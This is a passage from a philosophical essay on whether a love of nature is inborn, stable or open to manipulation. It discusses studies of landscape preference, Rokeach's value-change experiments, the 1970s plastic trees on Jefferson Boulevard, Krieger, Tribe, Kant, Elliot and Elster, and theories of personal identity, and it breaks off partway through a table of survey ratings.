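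Chang and colleagues cite other research that is awkward for biophilia, in which children preferred urban scenes to natural ones, though less so as they grew older. They reply that a trait can be partly heritable and still need the right environment to develop. That is true, and many inherited traits appear late. But if a preference for nature that appears at age eight supports the theory, and one that appears at thirty doesn't count against it, then the age at which the preference appears is a weak test of the theory.

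Even if the savanna hypothesis is correct, it doesn't explain Ruth's love of a dense spruce wood, which has no open view and very little grass. Evolution might have given her a general liking for green places, and her weekends might have turned it into a love of spruce woods.

### Agreement about landscapes

If people shared an inborn taste for certain landscapes, they should agree more about landscapes than about recent human inventions. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, tested this with pictures of faces, natural landscapes, the outsides and insides of buildings, and works of art. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), people rated how pleasing each picture was and also pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourites on the screen, which measured how much they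 wanted to go on looking. On both tasks, people agreed most about faces, then about landscapes, and very little about buildings or art.

Vessel and colleagues showed landscapes and the outsides of buildings to the same people and tested each person's consistency. People agreed with one another less about buildings, but they were as consistent with themselves about buildings as about landscapes. So the lower agreement doesn't come from people having weaker opinions about buildings and answering almost at random. Tastes in landscape were more widely shared than tastes in architecture, but no more stable.

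Vessel suggests that people come to value similar features in faces and landscapes because both matter to everyone's daily decisions, while few people have any practical need to judge a façade. According to the institute, earlier studies found that people tend to like landscapes with open views, water and signs of human use. A liking for signs of human use fits badly with a love of wilderness, so Ruth's taste may be less typical than the average result might imply.

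The line between natural and man-made things isn't perfectly neat. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, 22 classically trained women sang melodies as a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria, and read the words aloud as if to adults and to a baby. Listeners' preferences were highly individual. Human voices are as natural as faces, and people have just as much reason to pay attention to them. Speaking to a baby surely isn't an artefact, though opera perhaps is.

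Another result fits the division better. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* found that genes seemed to play no part in how typical a person's taste in abstract images was. Only environment seemed to matter, including the environment that family members shared, which is exceptional for a psychological trait in adults. If that holds for other kinds of art, the home a person grew up in may influence a taste for Mondrian more than a taste for mountains.

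### Less contact with nature

More than half of the world's people now live in cities, and researchers call the loss of everyday contact with nature the extinction of experience. The term suggests a cycle in which people who rarely go outdoors stop caring about nature and raise children who go out even less. People who visit woods more often tend to care about them more, but they may visit because they already care.

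In their twin study, Chang and colleagues estimated how far the influences on nature orientation overlapped with those on visits to public green spaces. The correlation was 0.59 for genetic influences but only 0.23 for the experiences that made one twin different from the other. So the experiences that led one twin to visit parks more often than the other were mostly not the ones that made one fonder of nature. Opening a park next to a block of flats may therefore increase visits without making many more people love nature. However, the twins were too old for the study to show much about the effect of a childhood without woods.

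In an experiment published in 2008, Peter Kahn and colleagues tested whether a picture of nature had the same effect as the real thing. People did mildly stressful tasks in an office. Some sat by a window with a view that included trees and water, others faced a large plasma screen showing the same view live, and others faced a blank wall. Heart rates recovered faster by the window than by the wall, and the screen did no better than the wall.

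This shows that a view can benefit people in a way that a good image of it doesn't, but not how firmly people prefer windows, since someone can love a view that has no effect on her pulse. A flat screen is also a poor substitute for the simulated woods where Ruth walks. The view on a screen doesn't change when someone moves her head, and Ruth's simulation could include the smell of resin.

### The same pictures, some time later

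A simpler way to measure how stable a taste is would be to ask people what they like, then ask again later. *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?* notes that researchers had rarely set out to do this, and collects figures from studies with other aims. When students rated the attractiveness of faces twice, a week apart, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. When nine adults judged geometric shapes twice, about five months apart, the average correlations were around 0.6 to 0.7.

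Those figures are fairly high for such trivial preferences, and part of the shortfall must be noise, since few people would give exactly the same ratings twice in one afternoon. The figures also concern particular pictures, so Ruth could rank ten photographs of forests quite differently next month and still prefer every one to a car park.

The same paper describes an experiment that artificially shifted people's preferences among faces and landscapes, but the shift was gone after a week. By contrast, Cutting had changed his students' choices of paintings by the end of term through repeated showings. The repetition may explain the difference, though Cutting did not test how long the effect lasted after the course.

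Some of the more striking evidence that tastes are stable comes from people with Alzheimer's disease. In *An Island of Stability*, patients ranked sets of eight pictures of the same kind by preference at two sessions. The researchers averaged how many places each picture moved between sessions, a measure taken from an earlier study by Andrea Halpern and colleagues. Completely reversing the order would give an average of 4, and shuffling it at random would give about 2.6. The patients were consistent about art and natural scenes, but not about photographs of faces.

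Kliem, Forster and Leder (2022), in *Aesthetic Preference for Negatively-Valenced Artworks Remains Stable in Pathological Aging*, had fifteen patients and fifteen healthy people of similar age and education rank artworks in the same way. The patients' preferences among pictures with a negative emotional tone stayed stable. The groups were small, and the patients were still well enough to do the task. But people with failing memory are unlikely to repeat a ranking just because they remember it, so they seem to respond to the pictures afresh and arrive at much the same order.

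Healthy people agree most about pictures of faces, yet those were the pictures the patients judged inconsistently. So a taste that nearly everyone shares won't necessarily be the last one patients lose.

### A message of 225 words

None of this evidence covers deliberate attempts to change a taste. Rokeach, whose list of terminal values includes "a world of beauty", spent years trying to change how people ranked the items on it. He thought that most people hold conflicting values without noticing, and that if someone points out the conflict, they become dissatisfied with themselves and adjust. He called this method self-confrontation. In his best-known experiments, he told students that people who ranked freedom high and equality low seemed to care about freedom mainly for themselves. Many of the students then ranked equality higher, and the change was still there up to 15 months later. They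 were also more likely to respond when the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, invited them to join.

Rokeach's student Charles Hollen, in *Value Change, Perceived Instrumentality, and Attitude Change* (1972), tried something similar for beauty, using ordinary persuasion. He gave 176 students at Michigan State University an extract of about 225 words from a speech by Rokeach. In it Rokeach said that people in an earlier study had ranked "a world of beauty" unexpectedly low, that this disappointed him, and that young and well-educated people ranked it higher. The students then answered five leading questions about environmental destruction. A control group of 143 read about child-rearing and student protest instead.

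| Average rank of "a world of beauty" (1 is most important, 18 least) | Before | Straight after |
|---|---|---|
| Students who read about beauty | 11.77 | 8.43 |
| Students who read about child-rearing | 11.09 | 11.00 |

Hollen tested some of the students again a month later. Among the 39 who had read about beauty, beauty had risen 3.31 places in their ranking of values at first and 3.87 places after a month. The message also made students more supportive of banning cars from cities and prohibiting non-returnable bottles. Of eight proposals, opinion changed most on those that students thought would do most for beauty.

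That is a large effect for a page of text, but it probably doesn't show that 225 words can make people love nature. The students knew that the man who had designed the ranking task wanted beauty to come higher. Hollen asked them only how important they thought beauty was, not whether they enjoyed landscapes more afterwards. The five questions were about pollution and spoiled surroundings, so the students may have loved beauty just as much as before but come to believe that it was in danger. That would be a change of belief, like Ruth's when she heard about the storm.

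The rankings also had room to rise. In an American survey that used the same list, described in the Religion Online article *Faith, Hope and Bigotry*, Christians, Jews and non-believers all ranked "a world of beauty" among the least important ends. Bardi and Goodwin note in *The Dual Route to Value Change* that people often hold values without ever having thought about them. In experiments, asking people to give reasons for such a value can change how much they care about it, but this fails when they already have arguments ready. So the values of someone who has paid for years to keep loggers out of a forest should be much harder to change than those of a first-year student filling in a questionnaire for course credit.

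Rokeach later tried his method on television. In 1979 the main channels in part of Washington State showed a half-hour programme that he had helped to design, while viewers in a comparison city could not see it. *The great American values test* (Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Grube, 1984) reported that people who watched it without interruption came to rank equality and a world of beauty higher, and gave more when campaigning groups, one of them environmental, later asked for donations. Giving money is better evidence of a change in values than ranking them differently. But viewers chose whether to watch to the end, and those who did may already have cared more about these values.

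Other researchers have had some success with self-confrontation. In *Value Self-Confrontation as a Method to Aid in Weight Loss*, Schwartz and Inbar-Saban (1988) used it with overweight adults, who lost more weight after learning that successful dieters valued wisdom above happiness. Grube (1994) reviewed the method in *Inducing Change in Values, Attitudes, and Behaviors* and concluded that it can produce long-term change, though psychologists did not know how it worked.

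It is less clear how long such changes usually last. Bardi and Goodwin argue that a single challenge normally has only a temporary effect, because people go back to their old habits of thought. They expect a lasting change to require either repeated challenges in the same direction or one that makes a person think hard. Hollen's students are a mild exception, if their new ranking was sincere. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviews 25 more recent experiments, most of them on university students. Only two measured people's values weeks later, one after four weeks and the other after three months. These experiments therefore can't show whether a person who came to value nature more at twenty would still do so at thirty.

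### Guessing at future tastes

People of all ages seem to think they have largely finished changing, so they may be poor judges of how much their own tastes will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 either how much they had changed in the past ten years or how much they expected to change in the next ten. At every age, people reported a lot of past change but predicted relatively little.

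In one of the studies, some people said how much they would pay now to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said how much they would pay to see their favourite band from ten years earlier. The first group offered $129 on average and the second $80. If the second group's experience is typical, the first group overestimated how long its enthusiasm would last.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg objected to the questions about whether particular preferences would change, according to the journalist David Berreby. Suppose a woman has a 30% chance of changing her taste in each of five things, such as food and music, over ten years, and that the five are independent. Her best guess about each taste is that it will stay the same, yet the chance that at least one will change is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. People like her will change 1.5 of the five tastes on average after predicting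 no change in any of them. They will seem to suffer from an illusion even though each of their answers was sensible.

This is a good objection to yes-or-no questions, but it doesn't apply to the concert tickets. A person who thinks there is a 30% chance that she will stop liking a band can offer 30% less for the ticket. The ticket study has a different weakness, because it didn't follow the same fans for ten years. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, complained more generally that Quoidbach and colleagues relied on people's memories of their former selves. If people exaggerate how different they used to be, their predictions may be more accurate than they seem.

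So Ruth can't tell how long her love of forests will last by asking herself. She may feel sure that it will last, but people of every age in the study felt that way about their tastes, including those who had recently changed.

### Johnny Cash and the battery

Ruth's switch would work without persuasion or walks. The closest case in the medical literature is that of a Dutch patient called Mr. B. in *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014). He had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years, and neither drugs nor therapy had helped enough. In 2006, when he was 59, surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward. His symptoms fell from extremely severe to mild within months, and he began to call himself "Mr. B. II".

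Music had never mattered much to him. He liked Dutch songs, the Beatles and above all the Rolling Stones, and his preferences had not changed for decades. About half a year after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio, and it moved him deeply. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and listened to almost nothing else for years. When the stimulators ran down or were accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash and played his old favourites again.

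Mantione and colleagues considered whether Mr. B.'s love of Cash was a new obsession. They thought not, because he enjoyed the songs, felt no anxiety before playing them and did not mind if something stopped him. They also suggested that the treatment may have changed his taste by making him more self-confident. When he played the songs he felt like the hero of a film, which suited his new confidence. The return of his old taste doesn't rule this out, since his confidence may also have faded when the battery ran down.

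Mr. B.'s case does count against one explanation from economics. By the time a battery failed, he had spent many hours listening to Cash and had presumably become good at it. On Stigler and Becker's account, that skill should have kept Cash's music easy for him to enjoy. The battery failure didn't erase the skill or change the price of his CDs, yet he went back to the Stones. An economist could still say that the current had been helping him get more pleasure from Cash's songs, but it is hard to see how that differs from saying that it changed his taste.

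He is only one patient, and nobody ran a blind test with the stimulator on and off. The surgeons also didn't choose which singer he would come to like. Stimulating a reward centre might well make music in general more enjoyable, and he may have taken to Johnny Cash because Cash happened to be on the radio at the time.

Experiments on healthy people support the idea that pleasure in music depends on this part of the brain. According to *Biological principles for music and mental health*, the more someone likes a piece, the more active the nucleus accumbens is while they listen. This is only a correlation, but researchers have also tested the effects of altering brain activity. In 2019, Laura Ferreri and colleagues reported that people enjoyed music more after taking a drug that raises levels of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, and less after taking one that blocks it. In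 2018, Ernest Mas-Herrero and colleagues found that magnetic pulses to the front of the brain could also raise or lower enjoyment, depending on their pattern.

These methods raise or lower pleasure while they last, but none of them lets a doctor remove a taste for quartets and leave a person's other pleasures alone. Ruth's switch is therefore far more precise than anything available to people with ordinary brains. Their tastes shift mostly through years of experience, in directions they don't fully choose.

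Ruth also wouldn't learn whether she valued forests for their own sake by finding out how hard it was to stop valuing them. Mr. B. loved Johnny Cash's music for itself, but he stopped loving it when the battery ran down. The left-handed man can't stop preferring left-handed scissors, even though he wants them only for cutting.

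## If people could be taught to prefer artificial nature, would anything be lost?

Governments can advertise and change what people see every day, though none has a switch like Ruth's. In early 1972 Los Angeles County installed about 900 plastic trees and shrubs along 1.68 miles of Jefferson Boulevard. A new culvert had left only 11 to 18 inches of soil on the median strip, too little for real trees. The artificial ones had factory-made leaves wired to plumbing pipes and stood in rock coated with epoxy. According to Time magazine, they cost $74,504 to install, or about $83 each, and the county pointed out that nobody would have to water or prune them.

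Within weeks someone had set fire to many of the trees and sawn up others. The county replaced them, but Time reported that the county's board of supervisors would grant no more contracts for plastic plants. *The Real Race Never Ends in L.A.*, a 1997 Los Angeles Times column, reports that garden clubs feared for the city's reputation and schoolchildren worried that birds would have nowhere to nest. By the time the county removed the plants in 1976, protesters had torn out about 50.

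### Krieger's argument

The planning scholar Martin Krieger had asked what was wrong with plastic trees before the county planted any. His *What's Wrong With Plastic Trees?* dates from 1971, and a later version appeared in *Science* in 1973. He answered that probably very little was wrong with them.

1. People learn to want rare environments, such as wilderness.
2. Governments and advertisers can steer what people learn to want.
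3. Artificial environments can cost less than rare natural ones and reach more people.
4. An environment is good to the extent that it satisfies people's wants, including wants that someone has taught them.
5. So a society can do well by teaching people to want environments that are cheap to provide.

To support the first step, Krieger described how a place comes to count as rare. Someone has to single it out, explain how it differs from similar places and persuade others that it matters. He also cited Niagara Falls, where it can take a good deal of engineering to maintain a spectacle that visitors think of as natural. In 1969 engineers had stopped the flow over the American side.

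The third step is weaker than it looks. Lawndale, a small city in the same county, laid plastic grass on a median strip, where it trapped cigarette butts and scraps of paper. The chairman of the planning commission said in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawndale Plans to Rid Hawthorne Blvd. of Astroturf* that the city had to buy vacuum cleaners instead of lawn mowers. But better plastic might solve that problem, and the argument would then depend on the fourth step.

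Krieger was uneasy about his own conclusion. He wrote that changing people's attitudes gives planners a way to influence things they normally treat as fixed, and he asked what purpose this would serve. He thought manipulating preferences tends to produce "systems that make no sense".

An invented example shows how that can happen. Each of a town's 10,000 residents would pay $30 for a street of real trees and $10 for a street of plastic ones. Real trees would cost the town $250,000 and plastic ones $75,000, so real trees would bring a net benefit of $300,000 − $250,000 = $50,000, and plastic ones only $100,000 − $75,000 = $25,000. An advertising agency then offers, for $50,000, to make everyone like plastic trees as much as real ones. The plastic trees and the campaign would together cost $125,000. Judged by residents' preferences after the campaign, the net benefit would be $300,000 − $125,000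 = $175,000, making this the best of the three plans. Judged by their original preferences, it would be $100,000 − $125,000, a loss of $25,000, making it the worst.

### Tribe's reply

The American legal scholar Laurence Tribe (1974), in *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees*, accepted that Krieger's conclusion follows if human wants are the only measure. On that measure, there would be nothing left to discuss if suitable "education" meant that people had no want that real trees served better. Tribe thought many people would still balk at this result and would be right to suspect that the analysis had left something out.

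Tribe objected to treating every value as somebody's personal preference. Suppose a woman wants to stop a strip mine because she feels for the animals and plants it would destroy. To win in court, she has to argue that hikers will lose a view or that other parks will become crowded. Tribe feared that if environmentalists kept talking this way, they would wear away the sense of obligation that had moved them to act. He did not object to cost-benefit analysis itself. He thought an analyst could include beauty or respect for future generations, for instance by working out what it would cost to insist on them.

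He also argued that the large environmental choices of his time would shape people's values as well as serve them. A generation that grows up beside plastic trees has different experiences from one that grows up beside real trees, and will probably come to want different things. Planners who ignore this are trying to satisfy preferences that their own decisions will change. A society that chooses its surroundings also partly chooses what its members will care about, and so what kind of society it will become.

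Krieger could agree with all of this and say that a society may choose to become one that likes plastic trees. Tribe answered that people are free when they choose what to want, not when they follow their wants wherever they lead. To make that choice without losing all continuity with their past, he argued, they need principles they regard as binding. This explains why the council in the example can't justify its campaign just by pointing to how pleased everyone will be afterwards. But it leaves open which principles to adopt, and a town could sincerely hold thrift to be one of them.

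Tribe worried less about artificiality itself than about imitations that hide damage, so that people stop noticing what they have destroyed. He thought that people can feel much the same awe before a spider's web as before the cathedral at Chartres, and that treating the existing order as sacred would block improvement. He even allowed that in some settings nothing is wrong with a plastic tree. Farber's *Plastic Trees Revisited* describes a later example, a prototype machine that nobody has to pretend is a real tree, with plastic leaves that capture carbon dioxide about 1,000 times faster than a real tree does.

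### Rights for a valley

Tribe proposed giving legal rights to natural objects. The lawyer Christopher Stone had suggested in 1972 that courts appoint guardians to bring cases on behalf of forests and rivers, much as they do for people who can't speak for themselves. Tribe pointed out that American law already gave rights to churches, partnerships and corporations. A court could override a forest's rights, as it sometimes overrides human rights, but the forest's defenders would no longer have to claim that a person, such as a hiker, had been harmed.

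He hoped the practice would change the people who took part in it. The law already protected laboratory mammals, whose pain is easy to imagine. If people got used to respecting creatures like these, their sympathy might extend to plants, and perhaps one day to canyons. So he too wanted institutions to reshape what people care about. He admitted that his scheme gave little guidance on how to decide actual cases, and that it was paradoxical to recommend selflessness on the grounds that it would be good for people.

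The philosopher Mark Sagoff replied in *On Preserving the Natural Environment*, published in the same law journal in 1974. He asked how a guardian could know what a natural object wants. The Walt Disney company had planned a ski resort in Mineral King, a valley in California's Sierra Nevada, and Sagoff joked that the valley might have welcomed one after a billion years of doing nothing. Tribe quoted the joke in the later version of his essay and agreed with its point. He said that rights for nature should rest on what people owe to it, and that nobody needed to guess at a valley's wishes. That avoids Sagoff's objection, but the guardian still has to decide whether respect for Mineral King rules out a ski lift.

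Sagoff argued that Americans owed it to their cultural tradition to preserve wild places, because they had long seen qualities they admired, such as freedom, in their wild rivers and mountains. If a campaign for plastic trees succeeded, later generations could still read that tradition's poems and look at its paintings, but they might no longer know from experience what their ancestors had seen in a forest. His argument is weaker in a country that never admired wilderness. Also, only people who still value the tradition would find it persuasive, and there would be few of them after a thorough enough campaign.

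### The boy with the reed

Kant considered artificial nature in section 42 of the *Critique of Judgement*. There he describes someone who takes more than a disinterested pleasure in natural beauty, because he also cares whether the beautiful thing exists. This person looks at a wild flower or a bird with admiration and love, alone and with no plan to tell anybody. He would be sorry if nature had no such thing, even if it brought him no benefit and some harm.

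Kant then supposes that someone tricks this nature lover by planting artificial flowers that look exactly like real ones. When he finds out, his interest disappears at once. He might still want the flowers to decorate a room and impress his visitors, but that is a different interest. Kant's other example is an innkeeper whose guests had come to enjoy the country air. There were no nightingales nearby, so he hid a boy in a thicket to imitate their song with a reed. The guests were delighted, but Kant says that nobody who discovered the trick would go on listening for long.

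The guests' reaction to the discovery doesn't prove that love of nature is object-directed. The sound was the same before and after, so they can't have wanted only the sound, but they may have wanted only the experience of hearing a real bird. They may also have stopped enjoying the song because they felt foolish. To rule that out, the innkeeper would have to tell them about the boy beforehand. Some people seem not to mind in such cases. Tribe mentions a hotel in San Francisco that played recorded bird calls from speakers hidden in real trees, and Ruth enjoys her simulated woods although she knows what they are.

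The wild flower is better evidence of an object-directed preference than the nightingale is. A person who would be sorry if nature lacked the flower, even if the flower did him some harm, wants more than to look at it. The guests have a similar preference if they still hope there are nightingales in the wood after they have gone home for good. Otherwise, they may just want to hear a real bird sing.

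Kant also explained why it matters that nature made the flower. Moral beings hope that their purposes can succeed in the world, and he thought that beauty nobody made to please us is a faint sign that they can. An artificial flower gives no such sign, because somebody made it to please us. He inferred that a lasting interest in natural beauty suggests a good character, and he said this interest was not common. So even if he was right that love of nature is object-directed, people could presumably lose it, and on his view the main concern would then be their moral character.

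### A forest put back

The flowers on Jefferson Boulevard fooled nobody, but a restored forest is a harder case because its trees are alive. Robert Elliot's *Faking Nature* (1982) is about mining companies' promise to put everything back after they dig up sand dunes. The promise rests on what Elliot called the restoration thesis, the idea that creating something of equal value later makes up for destroying something valuable now. He rejected the thesis even for a restoration that matched the original molecule for molecule.

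Elliot compared restored nature to forged art. A perfect copy of a Vermeer is worth less than the original because of where it came from, even though no one can see the difference. He thought wild places likewise owe part of their value to an unbroken natural history, which no repair can bring back. In his example, someone tricks John, a wilderness lover, into walking through a plastic forest, and then through a real one replanted after mining. John is better off in the second forest, but he doesn't get what he wanted in either.

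The Open University's *Exploring philosophy* (2018), a course built around Elliot's article, distinguishes two effects of learning a thing's history, a change in how much people value the thing and a change in how they perceive it. Visitors to the Hetch Hetchy valley in California see a beautiful lake among mountains. When they learn it is a reservoir, made by a dam that the conservationist John Muir fought to prevent, some may begin to see a flooded valley. A similar change in perception may be why Kant said the guests would no longer find anything beautiful in the boy's playing. Otherwise his remark fits badly with his view that a judgment of beauty depends on the pleasure of merely looking or listening.

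Eric Katz went further in 1992. According to the summary *Eric Katz, "The Big Lie"*, he compared restoration to putting furniture over a stain in the carpet and argued that the ability to repair an ecosystem feeds the dream of dominating nature. Elliot has since distanced himself from this view. Light (1998), in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, rejected the comparison with forgery and distinguished people who promise restoration as an excuse for destroying something from people who repair damage that others did long ago. Only the first group resembles forgers, while the second is more like a conservator cleaning a painting. In *"Faking nature" revisited*, Light adds that restorers do more good than harm. The comparison with art also weakens over time, because a forged Vermeer remains a forgery while almost everything in a restored wood will have grown there by itself three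 centuries after the planting.

Light's distinction doesn't refute Elliot, who can welcome the repair of an old mine and still deny that this justifies digging a new one. In *再生された自然はニセの自然か* ("Is restored nature fake nature?"), Yuichi Amitani agrees with Elliot that natural origin matters but doubts that this settles practical questions. A town with money for one project may have to choose between a small old wood and a large new one.

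If Elliot is right, people who had learned not to care whether a landscape was natural or artificial would still lose something when a natural one was bulldozed, even though they would not miss it. Someone who thinks that value depends on people's responses can deny this, but only by judging the loss by the taste those people had been taught.

### The fox and the grapes

In an old fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to introduce adaptive preferences, which are preferences that have shifted to fit what is available. The fox changes a belief about the grapes, but Elster was mainly interested in cases where the want itself changes. If wants are the only measure of harm, keeping the grapes from a fox who no longer wants them does him no harm, even if he stopped wanting them only because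 he couldn't have them.

Elster didn't condemn everyone who adjusts their desires to their circumstances. The Stoics trained themselves to want only what was within their power, and he called deliberate changes of this kind character planning. It differs from adaptive preference mainly in how the change comes about. An adaptive preference forms without the person intending or noticing it, whereas a character planner knows what he is doing and why. Adaptive preferences also tend to make people disparage what they can't have, as the fox did, while character planning tends to make them appreciate what they can have. A disappointed suitor might decide that the woman who refused him was vain, or he might pay more attention to the good qualities of the woman he married.

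A resident of Jefferson Boulevard who had loved the old street trees might find, some years after they were gone, that he now thought of them as messy things that dropped leaves on cars, much as the fox decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. His neighbour might know that no tree can grow in a foot of soil, and set out to enjoy the plastic ones for their colour while still thinking real trees better. She is planning her character, which seems hard to object to.

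The campaign Krieger had in mind fits neither description. In it, someone plans to change other people's tastes, and Elster treated manipulation as a separate problem. Krieger spoke of "conscious public choice", so perhaps the residents would vote for the campaign, knowing that it was meant to change their tastes. Those who voted for it would then resemble the neighbour, but its opponents would not, and neither would children too young to vote, who would probably be the easiest to teach.

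Elster also thought that a want can't be sour grapes if the person is free to have the alternative. So once people had grown fond of plastic trees, the county could offer them real ones at the same price. If most of them went straight back to real trees, their fondness had depended on having no choice. If they kept the plastic, it was no longer a case of sour grapes. But people would also keep the plastic if advertising had been effective enough, so this test can't rule out manipulation.

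Suppose Ruth learned that the last spruce forest in Karelia had burned down, and used her switch to escape the grief. She would be acting deliberately, like a character planner. But she would care less about what she had lost, like the fox, without having learned to value anything she still had. Elster's two signs usually go together in people, who can't simply delete a want, but they wouldn't in Ruth's case.

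### Who taught people to like wilderness?

Krieger's best reply is that his opponents acquired their own taste in much the same way. In *Mountain Gloom and Mountain Glory* (1959), the literary historian Marjorie Hope Nicolson showed that many seventeenth-century English writers thought of mountains as warts on the face of the earth. Poets and travellers taught later generations to admire them. Krieger drew on the historian Roderick Nash, who called wilderness a state of mind, and he described the American idea of it as the product of a political effort. The twin studies are consistent with a large role for such learning. Muir also taught people which landscapes to like, so any objection to such teaching would apply to him too.

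Krieger's concern for justice makes the case stronger. Everyone bears part of the cost of keeping a remote valley empty, but the people who visit it tend to have cars, holidays and money. A cleaner's family in Los Angeles may never see it. Krieger wrote that making the preservation of trees the highest good "has no place in an ethic of social justice". Cameron (2007) credits him with raising a legitimate concern that both conservationists, who wanted to use nature efficiently, and preservationists, who wanted to protect it at any cost, had neglected. When few people can afford to satisfy a taste, the rest are left with a longing they can't fulfil. If the cleaner's children could learn to get as much joy from a cheap artificial garden at the end of their street as from the Sierra, it seems callous to insist that they keep longing for the mountains.

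This is a strong argument for spending public money near where poor people live, but a weaker one for plastic trees, since the same money might buy a small park with real ones and nobody has shown that the cleaner would prefer the plastic. The campaign would also affect people unequally. The rich could still drive to the mountains and keep their old taste, while the poor, much like the fox, would learn to be content with what the county could afford.

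The two kinds of teaching also differ. People who read the mountain poets could go and look at a mountain, and some were presumably unimpressed. A campaign for plastic trees would work best on people who had spent little time among real ones. Krieger could meet this objection by letting the children get to know both before anyone asked which they liked, but he would then have to keep some real woods within reach of the city, which is the expense he hoped to avoid.

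## Does losing a taste make someone a different person?

A man who learned to prefer plastic trees would keep his name, his debts and his children. His wife might still say that he wasn't the man she married, but she would mean that he had changed, not that someone else had taken his place.

Philosophers distinguish two meanings of "the same person". Someone is numerically the same person after a change if the person before and the person after are one individual, just as a car is still the same car after a respray. Two new cars of the same model are numerically different, however alike they are. The wife is talking about qualitative identity, which depends on whether her husband has kept the features that made him who he was.

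If Ruth switched off her love of forests, she would be numerically the same person (leaving aside whether she survived the copying), and Daniel would still have a sister. But her love of forests may be a constitutive taste, meaning that losing it would make her a different person in the wife's sense, by some stated standard. Harry Frankfurt, Bernard Williams and Derek Parfit each offer a standard, and the three standards lead to different conclusions about Ruth.

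### When someone cannot bring herself to stop

In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), Harry Frankfurt distinguished caring about a thing from merely wanting it. A man may want an ice cream and forget about it when the van drives off. If he cares about something, he arranges his life around it, and what happens to it can hurt him. Some people care about something so much that they can't bring themselves to act against it, which Frankfurt called volitional necessity. His example was Martin Luther, who according to tradition said that he could do no other. Luther was physically able to recant, but he could not make himself want to.

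An addict may also be unable to do otherwise, but he may hate the craving that controls him. Frankfurt had in mind people who endorse this inability and would not want to lose it. The man who can't stop loving salted liquorice doesn't meet this condition, because he would willingly give up the taste.

Ruth might pass if she decided that life would be easier without her love of forests, reached for the switch, and found that she couldn't go through with it. Frankfurt described a mother who concludes that she should give up her child for adoption but finds, when the moment comes, that she can't. He came to think that limits like these make up a person's essential nature. Julia Butterfly Hill may have reached such a limit. She lived in a Californian redwood for 738 days from December 1997 to stop a lumber company from felling it, though what she couldn't abandon may have been a cause more than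 a taste.

One objection is that Ruth could get around any such limit by switching off her reluctance first and then her love of forests. Frankfurt would answer that if giving up that love is unthinkable for her, so is switching off her reluctance to do so. That seems right, but it means that she can't be sure beforehand whether the love is constitutive, since many people say they could never do something and then do it.

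### Something to go on living for

In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), the English philosopher Bernard Williams used the term "ground project" for a project, or a set of them, that gives a person a reason to go on living and gives their life much of its meaning. Wanting to finish a book or see his daughter grow up gives a man such a reason. Many other desires, such as wanting a gentle dentist next year, matter to him only because he already expects to be alive.

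Williams's best-known case of a man driven by a project is a version of Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti. Williams was interested in whether such a project could justify neglecting moral duties. Cross, in *Aesthetic Commitments and Aesthetic Obligations*, points out that Gauguin's project is also an aesthetic commitment, since he is pursuing the value he hopes to create in his paintings.

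A love of nature could presumably play the same part in someone's life, as it seems to have done for John Muir, but it probably doesn't for Ruth. Williams thought that people usually have several connected projects that keep them going, and that life would lose its meaning only if they lost all or most of them. Ruth has a brother, and no doubt friends and work. By this standard, her love of forests is constitutive only if most of the rest depends on it.

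People also recover from losing what they lived for. A dancer's knees give out at 35, and five years later she runs a bakery and is glad to be alive. Her friends don't think she has become someone else. Williams could reply that we should judge by what she wanted at 30, when a future without dancing held nothing for her. But that would show that she had reason to dread the future, not quite that the baker is a different person. The baker may also still love dancing even though she can no longer dance, whereas Ruth would stop loving forests she could still visit. Ruth's loss would change her character more than the dancer's did, though it would hurt less.

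### Counting the connections

Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that numerical identity matters less than people think, and that much of the importance they give it belongs to psychological connectedness, the direct links between a person's mind at one time and at another. For example, Ruth on Tuesday remembers what she did on Monday, carries out what she intended then, and still loves what she loved. Connectedness comes in degrees. Parfit called it strong if a person keeps at least half as many connections from one day to the next as nearly everyone actually does.

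Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ruth normally keeps 1,000 connections overnight, and that 40 of them belong to her love of forests, including her plans for Saturday and her habit of checking the news from Karelia. After pressing the switch she keeps the other 960, or 96%, so she is almost as connected as on any other morning.

It seems wrong, though, to give a love of forests the same weight as the memory of a postcode. Parfit partly agreed. He suggested giving more weight to connections that differ from person to person than to those millions of people share, such as the memory of how to speak English. If each of the 40 connections Ruth loses counts ten times as much as an ordinary one, she keeps 960 out of 1,360, or 71%. If each counts thirty times as much, she keeps 960 out of 2,160, or 44%, which is no longer strong. So the answer depends on how much her love of forests matters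 to who she is, which the counting was supposed to settle.

Parfit's standard is more useful for comparing the switch with ordinary life. If Ruth loses 5% of her connections each year, fewer than half will remain after 14 years. She may then be less connected to her present self than she would be the morning after pressing the switch, even with the tenfold weighting. Someone who thinks the switch would make her a different person should probably think the same about growing older.

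### From classical to pop

In the first study in *The Aesthetic Self* (Fingerhut, Gomez-Lavin and colleagues, 2021), 359 German adults each imagined a single change in their own lives. They then rated how far they would still be the same person, from 1 (completely) to 7 (not at all).

| Imagined change | Average rating |
|---|---|
| From religious faith to atheism | 4.12 |
| From liking classical music to liking pop | 3.81 |
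| From indifference to a passion for hiking | 3.55 |
| From working as a lawyer to teaching | 3.48 |
| From hating housework to enjoying vacuuming | 3.40 |
| From indifference to a passion for video games | 3.37 |
| From a liberal political party to a conservative one | 3.30 |
| From Germany to the southern hemisphere | 3.06 |
| From the inner city to the suburbs | 2.58 |
| From liking spicy food to liking mild food | 2.48 |

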